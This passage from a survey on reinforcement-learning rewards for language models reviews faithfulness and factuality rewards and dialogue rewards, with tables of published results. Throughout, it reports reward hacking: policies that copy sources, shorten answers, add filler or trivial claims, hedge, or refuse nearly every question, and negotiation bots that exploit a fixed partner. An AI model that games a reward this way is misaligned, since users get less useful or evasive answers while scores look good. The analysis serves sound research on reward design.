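| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

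The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because its policy hardly answered anything. An error rate is informative only alongside a count of what the model wrote. Authored-Sentence Credit improved both measures in all 20 combinations of model and question set, lowering the median error rate by 38% and raising the median number of supported authored sentences by 46%. The three other methods in the table lowered the error rate by 31% to 36% at the median, but in 55 of their 60 results the model also copied more, wrote less, wrote sentences with less content or refused more often.

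The size of the improvement depends on the judge. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, a set of questions asking for simple explanations, the error rate measured by the judge model fell from 6.0% to 3.4% after training. A separate checker rejected far more sentences, 29.1% before training and 21.2% after. Human annotators also found an improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on 250 ELI5 questions, where the share of the model's authored sentences that were unsupported fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

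The evidence that readers prefer Authored-Sentence Credit's answers is weaker. In 75 comparisons with the untrained model, annotators preferred the new answer in 22, preferred the untrained model's in 12 and called the rest ties, a difference that could be due to chance. They preferred the new answers to those from GRPO with a KL penalty by 28 to 14. Two language-model judges rated the new answers about equal to the untrained model's, and rated the other methods' answers equal to the untrained model's or worse, even though every method had raised the reward. Authored-Sentence Credit ended with a lower average reward than GRPO with a KL penalty, 90.6 against 92.7, so choosing between the two policies by reward would have picked the wrong one.

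Each test closes a specific loophole. When the researchers removed the copying test for Qwen3.5-9B, copied text rose to 33.3%, more than before training. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on a held-out set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The copying test detects only identical wording, so a policy could still evade it. If the policy copied a sentence but changed every fifth word, no run of five words would match, and the sentence would count as authored. The trained policies did not learn to do this. They wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations, but larger models or longer training might give a different result.

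The method also discourages correct refusals. The judge model found that the passages did not contain the answer in 85.4% of the cases where the untrained models refused. A refusal usually earns no credit, so the trained models answered most of these questions anyway. In 181 such cases, the judge preferred the new answer only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers suggest adding a separate objective for justified refusals. Some other methods add rewards for detail and relevance, which can discourage empty answers without treating copying as worthless.

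### When copying is a fault

Some researchers deliberately train models to copy. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that models which copied more from retrieved passages made up less. For 365 questions, they generated ordinary answers and heavily copied ones, then filtered them for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. They used DPO to train models to prefer the best of the heavily copied answers.

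The researchers tested the models on FaithEval, where the passages contain deliberately false claims and the "correct" answer is the one in the passage. A trained Llama-3-8B model gave that answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the strongest alternative, which had used 18,000 training examples. The comparison is not quite even, because 241 of the trained model's 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though the researchers removed them from the test. On ConFiQA, another set with altered passages, the trained model scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best alternative that also hadn't trained on that set.

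Long and colleagues also added the correct answer to the end of the preferred response whenever they knew it. Without this step, copying alone often left accuracy close to the untrained model's. They distinguish selective copying from blind copying. Their model's responses had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5. A rival method that favors copying as the model writes had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, but its responses contained the right answer 17.9% of the time on FaithEval, compared with 37.2% for theirs.

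Copying helps most when the passage states the answer. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed, the Llama-3-8B model's accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 75.5% for a model prompted to rely on the passages. Where experts had initially disagreed, the figures were 51.3% and 48.9%. A model that relies more on its passages will also repeat their mistakes, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. FaithEval rewards this behavior, so a high score there shows faithfulness rather than factuality.

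Readers sometimes want quotations, especially when they need to check an answer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had crowd workers rate answers to 480 questions. Some answers were mostly marked quotations with citations, while others reworded or condensed the same material. Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence against its sources than a quoted one. But they rated the quoted answers less fluent and less useful than the condensed ones.

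One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave each director's name and nationality but left out the "no" that the condensed answer included. Quotation also worked poorly when someone wanted an explanation suitable for a third-grader, since the sources were not written for children. But for a medical or legal question, exact wording that a reader can check quickly may be worth some loss of fluency.

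Copying is therefore a fault when it replaces the selecting, combining or simplifying that the task calls for, or when researchers present the result as better writing. Both conditions hold for the policies that GRPO trained on the plain faithfulness reward. Their instructions were to answer in their own words and without citation markers, so readers got copied text with no quotation marks or indication of which passage it came from.

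## How does a faithfulness reward come to pay for saying less?

Most faithfulness rewards are precision-oriented, meaning they depend only on the share of a text's claims that are supported and ignore what the text leaves out. A policy can therefore raise its reward by omitting the claims least likely to be supported, even if readers need that information.

### The arithmetic of leaving claims out

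Suppose a model could make five claims about a topic, with probabilities of being supported of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The table shows what happens as the model drops the riskiest claims one by one. The last column assumes the errors are independent.

| Claims kept | Expected supported claims | Expected share supported | Chance that all are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.04 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
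| 4 | 3.54 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the answer with the highest expected reward contains only the safest claim. Adding a claim raises the expected share only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there, and none is more likely than the safest one. Cutting the answer to that one claim raises the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.99, but the reader loses about three supported claims.

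Some rewards are 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. They create an even stronger incentive to say less, because each extra claim multiplies the expected reward by the probability that the claim is supported. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being supported cuts the expected reward in half.

### Four ways to say less

Suppose an article reports that a drug halved the number of strokes in a trial with 400 patients but caused serious bleeding in 3% of them. A typical faithfulness checker would find nothing unsupported in any of these outputs:

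| Exploit | Output | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a detail | "In a trial with 400 patients, a drug halved the number of strokes." | A checklist of important points |
| Shortening | "A drug prevented strokes." | Counts of words and claims |
| Hedging or vagueness | "A drug may have affected some patients' health." | A test of how informative each claim is |
| Refusing | "I can't summarize this article." | The refusal rate |

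The hedged version passes the consistency check because "may have" follows from "did". Leaving out claims does not always make a text shorter, since a policy can fill the space with safer statements.

Shortening is the easiest exploit to spot. Roit and colleagues' smallest model halved its summaries, and answers shrank to 14 words in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five published methods. One of these, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Its biographies had the highest share of supported claims in the comparison, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with the untrained model's 12.0. The reward was probably not the main cause, because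 the model already wrote three-word biographies after the supervised stage, which had trained it on short answers.

### A reward for correct, detailed and relevant answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent several of these exploits. They studied factuality rather than faithfulness. The model answers questions from memory, and a program called VeriScore extracts its claims and checks them against web search results. The incentive to say less is the same, because VeriScore checks only the claims the model makes.

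A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. If the reward also counts the number of correct claims, the model can raise its score by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was long and accurate but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

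Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. Preference is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added 1 to T, the number of claims, to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favors longer answers. An answer with a single, correct claim scores 0.5, while an answer with four correct claims out of five scores 0.67, even though a smaller share of its claims is correct. In the five-claim example, the first term is highest with three claims (0.710), almost as high with four (0.708), and much lower with one (0.495). Adding the detail term with λ = 0.1 makes four claims the best choice.

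The added 1 matters less as answers get longer. If every claim is correct, going from one claim to two raises the first term by 0.17, but going from 20 to 21 raises it by only 0.002.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The hallucination rate, the share of claims that VeriScore did not find support for, fell by 23.1 percentage points. Correct claims per answer rose by 23%, from 23.5 to 29.0. This version of the reward left out the detail term (λ = 0). The table shows the effect of each combination, including how often GPT-4o judged the new answer better than the untrained model's.

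| Terms in the reward | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Correctness | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Correctness and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Correctness and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

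The preference term matters most. Without it, rewarding correctness and detail produced the highest share of correct claims, but GPT-4o chose these answers least often. They contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Removing the detail term from the full reward at λ = 0.01 reduced the number of correct claims by about four per answer and slightly raised the preference rate.

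With the correctness term alone, the number of correct claims still rose. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that such a reward shortens answers, because every version in the table included the added 1, so none tested the plain share of correct claims.

The supervised stage before reinforcement learning gives a better idea of what happens when the target for an answer is only the share of its claims that are correct. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest share. This reduced the number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

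No human rated the answers. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with about a tenth as many steps, they did not get the published gains. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, but the number of correct claims fell on both. Such a short run is weak evidence about the full method.

Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true claims that don't address the question. The trained model included at least one in 36% of its biographies. Training may not have caused this, because the untrained model wrote filler too. The 36% figure may also be too high, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the decisions to label a claim irrelevant.

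### Trivial and repeated claims

Rewards that count claims can also overvalue statements that tell the reader nothing new. *Core* (2024) describes two ways a model can inflate the share of supported claims. It can write vague statements that are bound to be true, such as that the subject of a biography was born and had parents. It can also repeat or paraphrase its highest-confidence claim.

Repetition would beat every option in the five-claim example. If the model states its safest claim five times in different words, the expected share stays at 0.99, and the first term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward rises to 4.95/6, or 0.83. The detail term would rise too. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

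A summary may not need extra claims to score higher. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested adding the phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. These additions can raise a summary's score without making it more accurate.

Trained policies learn to write trivial statements. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with VeriScore as the reward. Its answers became more superficial, and its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

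### Measuring what a policy leaves out

A program can detect omissions in X-ray reports by checking them against a fixed list of medical conditions. Most questions have no such list, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers them all, up to 0.2 more for optional ones. An answer with three of four required points therefore scores 0.6.

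They trained two models with an all-or-nothing support reward and then tried a combined reward:

reward = 0.5 × (1 if fully supported) + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison. Its checklists contained facts that the model stated in eight sampled answers before training and that a program confirmed in Wikipedia. This rewarded the policy for including facts it probably already knew. The table shows the paper's results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions based on Wikipedia, and Wang, Yang and colleagues' results for the other two models.

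| Model | Measure | Before training | Support reward only | Support and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | 21.4% | 41.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Checklist coverage | 45.9% | 33.4% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8B) | Fully supported answers | 20.6% | 51.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8B) | Checklist coverage | 36.4% | 16.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Supported share of claims | 43.5% | 72.4% | 55.2% |
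| Qwen2.5-14B | Supported claims, relative to a target of 32 | 66.1% | 36.9% | 68.1% |

In all three cases, rewarding only support made the answers better supported but less complete. Adding a coverage reward restored the lost content, and support lost much of its earlier gain but stayed above its starting level. Rewarding only coverage raised Qwen3-4B's coverage to 54.6% but cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%.

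On two other question sets, however, Li, Wang and colleagues' support-only model made about as many supported claims as before training. But a judge model preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.8% of the time on one set and 15.3% on the other, so the answers had probably become worse in ways that counting claims doesn't detect.

In an earlier study, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an all-or-nothing reward and a penalty of up to 0.2 for uninformative answers. Among answers based on a supplied document, the share that was fully supported rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Because 85.2% of the claims were supported before training and 95.4% afterwards, the model had dropped about half of its supported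 claims, from about 12.1 to 5.9 per answer, along with most of the unsupported ones.

They tried two replacements for the penalty:

- A bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge disliked the false details in the untrained model's answers.
- A reward for the number of claims relative to the untrained model did make answers longer, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the options they tested. It paid for false claims as well as true ones, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' detail term counts only correct claims.

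### User profiles that neglected most of their sources

A reward can also lead to omissions without making the text shorter. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at LinkedIn to summarize what the company knows about a member, from sources including their profile, professional records, job searches and past applications. A larger model uses the summary to predict whether the member will apply for a particular job. The reward depends on that prediction, so it measures usefulness for one task rather than faithfulness.

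One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The other used log-probabilities:

reward = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The log-probability reward, which the researchers capped at 6, keeps rising after the prediction is right. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 90% to 99%, the reward rises from 2.2 to 4.6, while the simpler reward stays at 1. The log-probability reward therefore favors evidence that raises the probability of the correct answer substantially over details that change it only slightly.

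The log-probability summaries focused on members' recent activity and used little from the other sources. In the published example, the summary repeats that the member has applied for similar jobs and omits the Linux and network security skills that appear in the summary from the simpler reward.

A language model rated the summaries for coverage, defined as the share of sources that they reflect. The average was 80.1% with log-probabilities and 80.7% with the simpler reward, so the neglect hardly showed in this score. A brief mention may be enough for a source to count. The differences were larger for accuracy (84.7% against 89.5%) and conciseness (75% against 94%).

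### Rewards for "I don't know"

Refusing to answer can be better than answering falsely, so some rewards give credit for refusing. The amount of credit determines how sure a policy should be before it answers. The table compares Wang, Yang and colleagues' 2025 reward for short answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, and KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested.

| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
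|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for refusing. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is above 2/3. A model is rarely that likely to be right on hard questions, so refusing usually has the higher expected reward.

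Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth run, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. That run used a lower learning rate and began with a supervised stage that had made refusals rare. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, so a policy that almost never refuses is rarely rewarded for doing so.

Under Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, refusing every question would earn the maximum. The KL penalty prevents this by tying the policy to the starting model's probabilities. Because correct answers and refusals earn the same reward, the ratio between them in theory stays the same while wrong answers become rare. Suppose the starting model would give 60 correct answers, 38 wrong answers and 2 refusals in 100 attempts at a question. The new policy would refuse it 2/62 of the time, or 3%. If the starting model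 would give 2 correct answers, 94 wrong answers and 4 refusals, the new policy would refuse 4/6 of the time, or 67%.

The KL penalty works only if it is strong enough. In one comparison, a KL weight of 0.001 let the policy exploit the reward with overly short answers, while a weight of 0.003 kept the answers informative. Training also stopped if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

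### Telling honest uncertainty from evasion

A hedge is honest if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model writes "probably" before claims like the fourth one in the example, about 70% of those claims should be true. A model that hedges every claim equally doesn't help readers decide which ones to trust. Similarly, an honest model refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong.

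Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model refused to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions.

| Measure | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, refusals allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
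| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when it had to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

If the model had refused at random, its accuracy on the remaining questions would not have changed. The large increase shows that it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. The last row shows that it had not forgotten the answers, although an evasive model could pass that test too.

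Accuracy on attempted questions can be misleading if a model attempts very few. Amatya and colleagues tested a published KnowRL model on 500 factual questions. It correctly answered 5.71% of the questions it attempted, compared with 2.00% for the model it started from. But it refused 93.0% of all the questions, up from 10.2%, and gave two correct answers, down from nine.

For long answers, the equivalent test is to count true and false claims separately. In biographies written by Chen, Asai and colleagues' model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. Wang, Yang and colleagues' 2025 model, by contrast, lost half of its supported claims. Its answers had far fewer errors to begin with, so it could cut less without losing supported claims, and it was trained without a KL penalty.

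Whether a model refuses to answer may also depend on the prompt. In another of Wang, Yang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, half of the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When test prompts left out this instruction, the model never identified an unanswerable question.

A model that refuses a whole question also withholds the parts of the answer it knows. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable" and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. The labels came from VeriScore checks, and the models learned them by imitation rather than from a reward. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised a score combining the share and number of supported claims from 61.5 to 71.8. Training the model instead to refuse when it was likely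 to be wrong lowered the score to 24.2.

Luo and colleagues also found that the labels distinguished sound steps from unsound ones better than an untrained model of the same size did when asked to judge them. When they switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, so the labels influenced what the models included. With the labels unchanged, the Qwen3 models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter than before training. The training examples either softened or removed unreliable content, and where a model removes it, readers can't tell that anything is missing.

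## What happened when dialogue models were trained on automatic scores?

The results were mixed, and the evidence is thinner than for summarization. Rewards that combined several scores made chatbots less repetitive in simulated conversations and more consistent with the personal facts they had been assigned. But some chatbots exploited their rewards, for example by asking a question every turn or repeating the same personal fact. In a 2020 study, people who chatted with the bots rated those trained on signals like sentiment lower on average than the bot before reinforcement learning.

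### Why one reference reply says little

Two good summaries of an article usually share some words because both have to cover its main content, but two good replies to the same message may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. In the recorded reply, the other person declines and proposes something active, while the model's reply accepts the suggestion and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

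Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated how appropriate replies were, from 1 to 5. The results exclude two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The replies were for 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: a random one, three from models and one written by a person. The table shows the rank correlation between several scores and the human ratings.

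| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word sequences | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, average of all words | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Embeddings, best match for each word | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Another group of raters | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation below about 0.2 could be due to chance, so none of the scores showed a clear correlation on Ubuntu. The replies ranged from random to human-written, so they should have been easy to rank. Even the best correlation, 0.36 for BLEU on Twitter, depended partly on common words, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed those words and punctuation.

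The embedding scores were wrong in a different way. In one Twitter conversation, someone feels sadder than ever and a friend asks why. A model's next reply, "i'm just so happy for you", got high embedding scores, probably because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", which appears in the recorded reply.

A reward based on a single reference would lower the probability of many good replies. Most of the experiments below used rewards that don't need a reference.

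### Rewards for keeping a conversation going

Early neural chatbots often answered "I don't know", because that reply is common in training data and fits almost any question. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, designed a reward to prevent this. It has three parts:

ease of answering: r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ [log p(s | reply) / words in s]

new information: r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

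coherence: r₃ = log p(reply | context) / words in reply + log p(previous turn | reply) / words in previous turn

The sum in r₁ runs over eight dull responses s, such as "I have no idea". A reply gets a higher r₁ if a supervised model assigns these responses a low probability of following it. In r₂, h and h′ are the vectors for the same speaker's last two turns, so r₂ is low when the speaker repeats themselves. The second half of r₃ penalizes replies that would fit anything, because it's hard to guess the question from "I don't know". The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

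During training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns. Crowd workers then compared the trained model with an earlier model that chose replies using a score much like r₃.

| Comparison | New model preferred | Earlier model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of single replies | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of simulated conversations | 72% | 12% | 16% |

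The reward clearly improved the simulated conversations but made little difference to single replies. However, no people talked to the bots. In one published example, two copies of the earlier model keep saying "See you later" to each other, a loop that a human partner would probably break. Avoiding such loops may account for much of the 72%.

The new model tended to end its replies with a question, which makes them easier to answer but can be evasive. When asked for its full name, it replied "What's yours?" It could also get stuck in longer loops, because r₂ compares only a speaker's last two turns. In one conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "twelve".

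They also found that the model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic. The formula for r₂ may encourage this because r₂ has no upper limit. It is 0.11 when the cosine between two turns is 0.9 and 1.20 when the cosine is 0.3, and it keeps growing as the cosine approaches 0.

### Negotiating for points

These problems can still occur when the reward measures success exactly but doesn't score the language itself. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued them differently. The reward was the value of the items a bot obtained, up to 10 points, or 0 if there was no deal.

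When Lewis and colleagues trained both negotiation bots at once, the bots' messages drifted away from human language. Pang and colleagues cite this as a case where the reward didn't penalize nonsensical sentences because it depended only on the outcome. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one bot fixed as a supervised model and trained only the other. They also added one update that imitated human negotiators after every four reinforcement learning updates.

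The table shows the results of negotiations with the fixed bot and with people. A bot that used planning simulated how the negotiation might continue after each of ten possible messages, then sent the most promising one.

| Training | Points against the fixed bot | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
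| Imitation, with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the fixed bot by 1.7 points but slightly lowered it against people. The trained bots often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked on the fixed bot, which compromised too readily, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The version that also used planning opened some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" before making a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners.

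A policy can exploit weaknesses in a simulated partner, just as it can in a scoring formula. Li and colleagues' conversations between two copies of a chatbot carry the same risk.

### Learning from users' reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) avoided simulated partners by using real conversations. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they recorded people chatting with over 40 different bots and computed rewards from the transcripts. Some rewards depended on the user's reaction, such as positive sentiment, laughter (the number of times "ha" appeared) or the number of words typed. Others depended on the bot's behavior, such as whether it asked questions.

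Researchers trained new bots offline, on a fixed set of recorded conversations, without trying out new replies on users. This is safer, but the bots can overestimate the value of replies that never occur in the recordings. Without a KL penalty, they learned to ask a question every turn and always use the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, their language stayed more natural, and they became polite and cheerful instead.

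In a follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used about three times as many recorded exchanges. They computed 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies users had voted for. Conversation length was not among them.

Both studies also trained separate bots, each on a single reward with a KL penalty. New users chatted with each bot and rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The table gives the sum of the five ratings, out of 35. The studies used different data and raters, so scores are comparable only within a column.

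| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Questions from the bot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Users' votes on replies | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Embedding similarity to the user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Word overlap with the user's message | – | 14.60 |
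| Low repetition by the bot | – | 15.48 |
| Positive sentiment from the bot | – | 12.05 |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.03 |

The margin of error is about 2 points for most of these totals, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. User sentiment did best in 2019 but was only average in 2020. The most consistent result is that embedding similarity did poorly in both years, perhaps because a reply can resemble the user's message without adding anything to it.

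None of the rewards raised the total score above 16.03, the score of the model before reinforcement learning. The best bot trained on a combination of rewards scored 12.18, or 8.70 without the KL penalty and other safeguards. Its diversity rating fell from 4.05 to 2.65, and the trained bots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the policy settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. Rewarding low repetition worked best, perhaps because it counteracted a side effect of the training.

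Users' reactions to a bot can be misleading. Among the bots trained on a single reward in 2020, the one trained to express positive sentiment got the lowest total rating, with 1.88 for diversity, but drew the most positive reactions from users. People may answer a cheerful bot politely even if they find it dull.

Users voted too rarely to provide much training data, and the bot trained on their votes did not receive better votes than the others.

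### Staying consistent with a persona

A chatbot that says it has two dogs should not later say it has no pets. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of consistency with Persona-Chat, a dataset in which pairs of crowd workers chat while playing characters described by four or five short facts. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) treated the problem as entailment, using a classifier to label each pairing of a persona fact with a reply as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

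Two studies turned this classifier into a reward. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used

consistency = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

where the maximum is over all the persona's facts. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used

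consistency = average entailment probability − 2 × average contradiction probability

If a persona has five facts and the classifier is always certain, a reply that repeats one fact gets 1 under Song and colleagues' formula and 0.2 under Mesgar and colleagues'. Repeating a second fact raises only the latter score, to 0.4. A reply unrelated to the persona gets 0 under both, even if it fits the conversation perfectly.

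Both formulas therefore reward a bot for talking about itself. When Mesgar and colleagues trained a bot on consistency alone, it repeated that it fixed airplanes, no matter what its partner wrote. Another bot, whose only persona fact was that it liked hunting, responded to a greeting by writing "hunting" five times.

They added rewards for similarity to the partner's last message, for fluency (the probability a language model gives to the reply) and for not repeating words. The table shows the effect of each reward alone and in combination. The first three columns give the classifier's labels for pairs of a persona fact and a reply.

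| Reward | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 34.0% | 64.6% | 1.4% | 36.2% |
| Similarity to the last message | 12.2% | 86.3% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Fluency | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| No repeated words | 3.5% | 95.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| All four | 14.1% | 84.5% | 1.3% | 9.6% |

The fluency reward led to the fewest contradictions because nearly all the replies were neutral. A low contradiction rate can therefore mean that a bot hardly mentions its persona, just as a summarization model can avoid mistakes by saying less.

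Song and colleagues also saw quality fall when they rewarded only consistency. Variety, measured as the share of distinct word pairs in the replies, fell from 8.2% to 5.2%. They then added a reward from a second classifier, which they trained to tell human replies from generated ones and kept updating as the policy changed. With both rewards, variety rose to 12.8%. An entailment model that they had not used in training classified 19.1% of replies as following from the persona, up from 13.2%, and 5.6% as contradicting it, down from 12.1%.

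Mesgar and colleagues provide the better human evidence. For 100 conversations, seven judges compared the supervised model's replies with those of the model trained on all four rewards.

| Judges' rating | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the persona | 43.7% | 52.7% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Contradictory | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

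The combined reward made replies more consistent without making them less plausible. But judges counted a reply as consistent only if it was relevant to a persona fact, so their instructions, like the reward, favored replies that mentioned the persona. In one published example, the partner mentions cooking and the trained bot answers that it loves to cook and has two dogs. The dogs are in the persona but are irrelevant to the conversation.

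Training also left some contradictions that require common sense to detect. One persona did not believe in God and his wife had left him, but the trained bot wrote that he liked going to church to sing with her.

Song and colleagues could not use human ratings to confirm their gain in consistency, because the judges labeled most of the sampled replies neutral. Five judges gave the team's model an average of 1.20 out of 2 for overall quality, compared with 1.12 for the next-best model.

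A reward can also discourage contradictions within the conversation. *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (2022) describes a classifier trained on human-labeled contradictions, whose score for "coherent" serves as the reward. The same classifier can choose among several candidate replies without further training the chatbot.

### Staying faithful to a document

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the chatbot receives a document or a few facts and has to base its replies on them. *FaithDial* (2022) defines a reply as faithful if it follows from one or more of the supplied facts. This is stricter than requiring only that replies avoid contradicting the facts. For example, a remark about the bot's own hobbies is unfaithful even though it contradicts nothing in the document.

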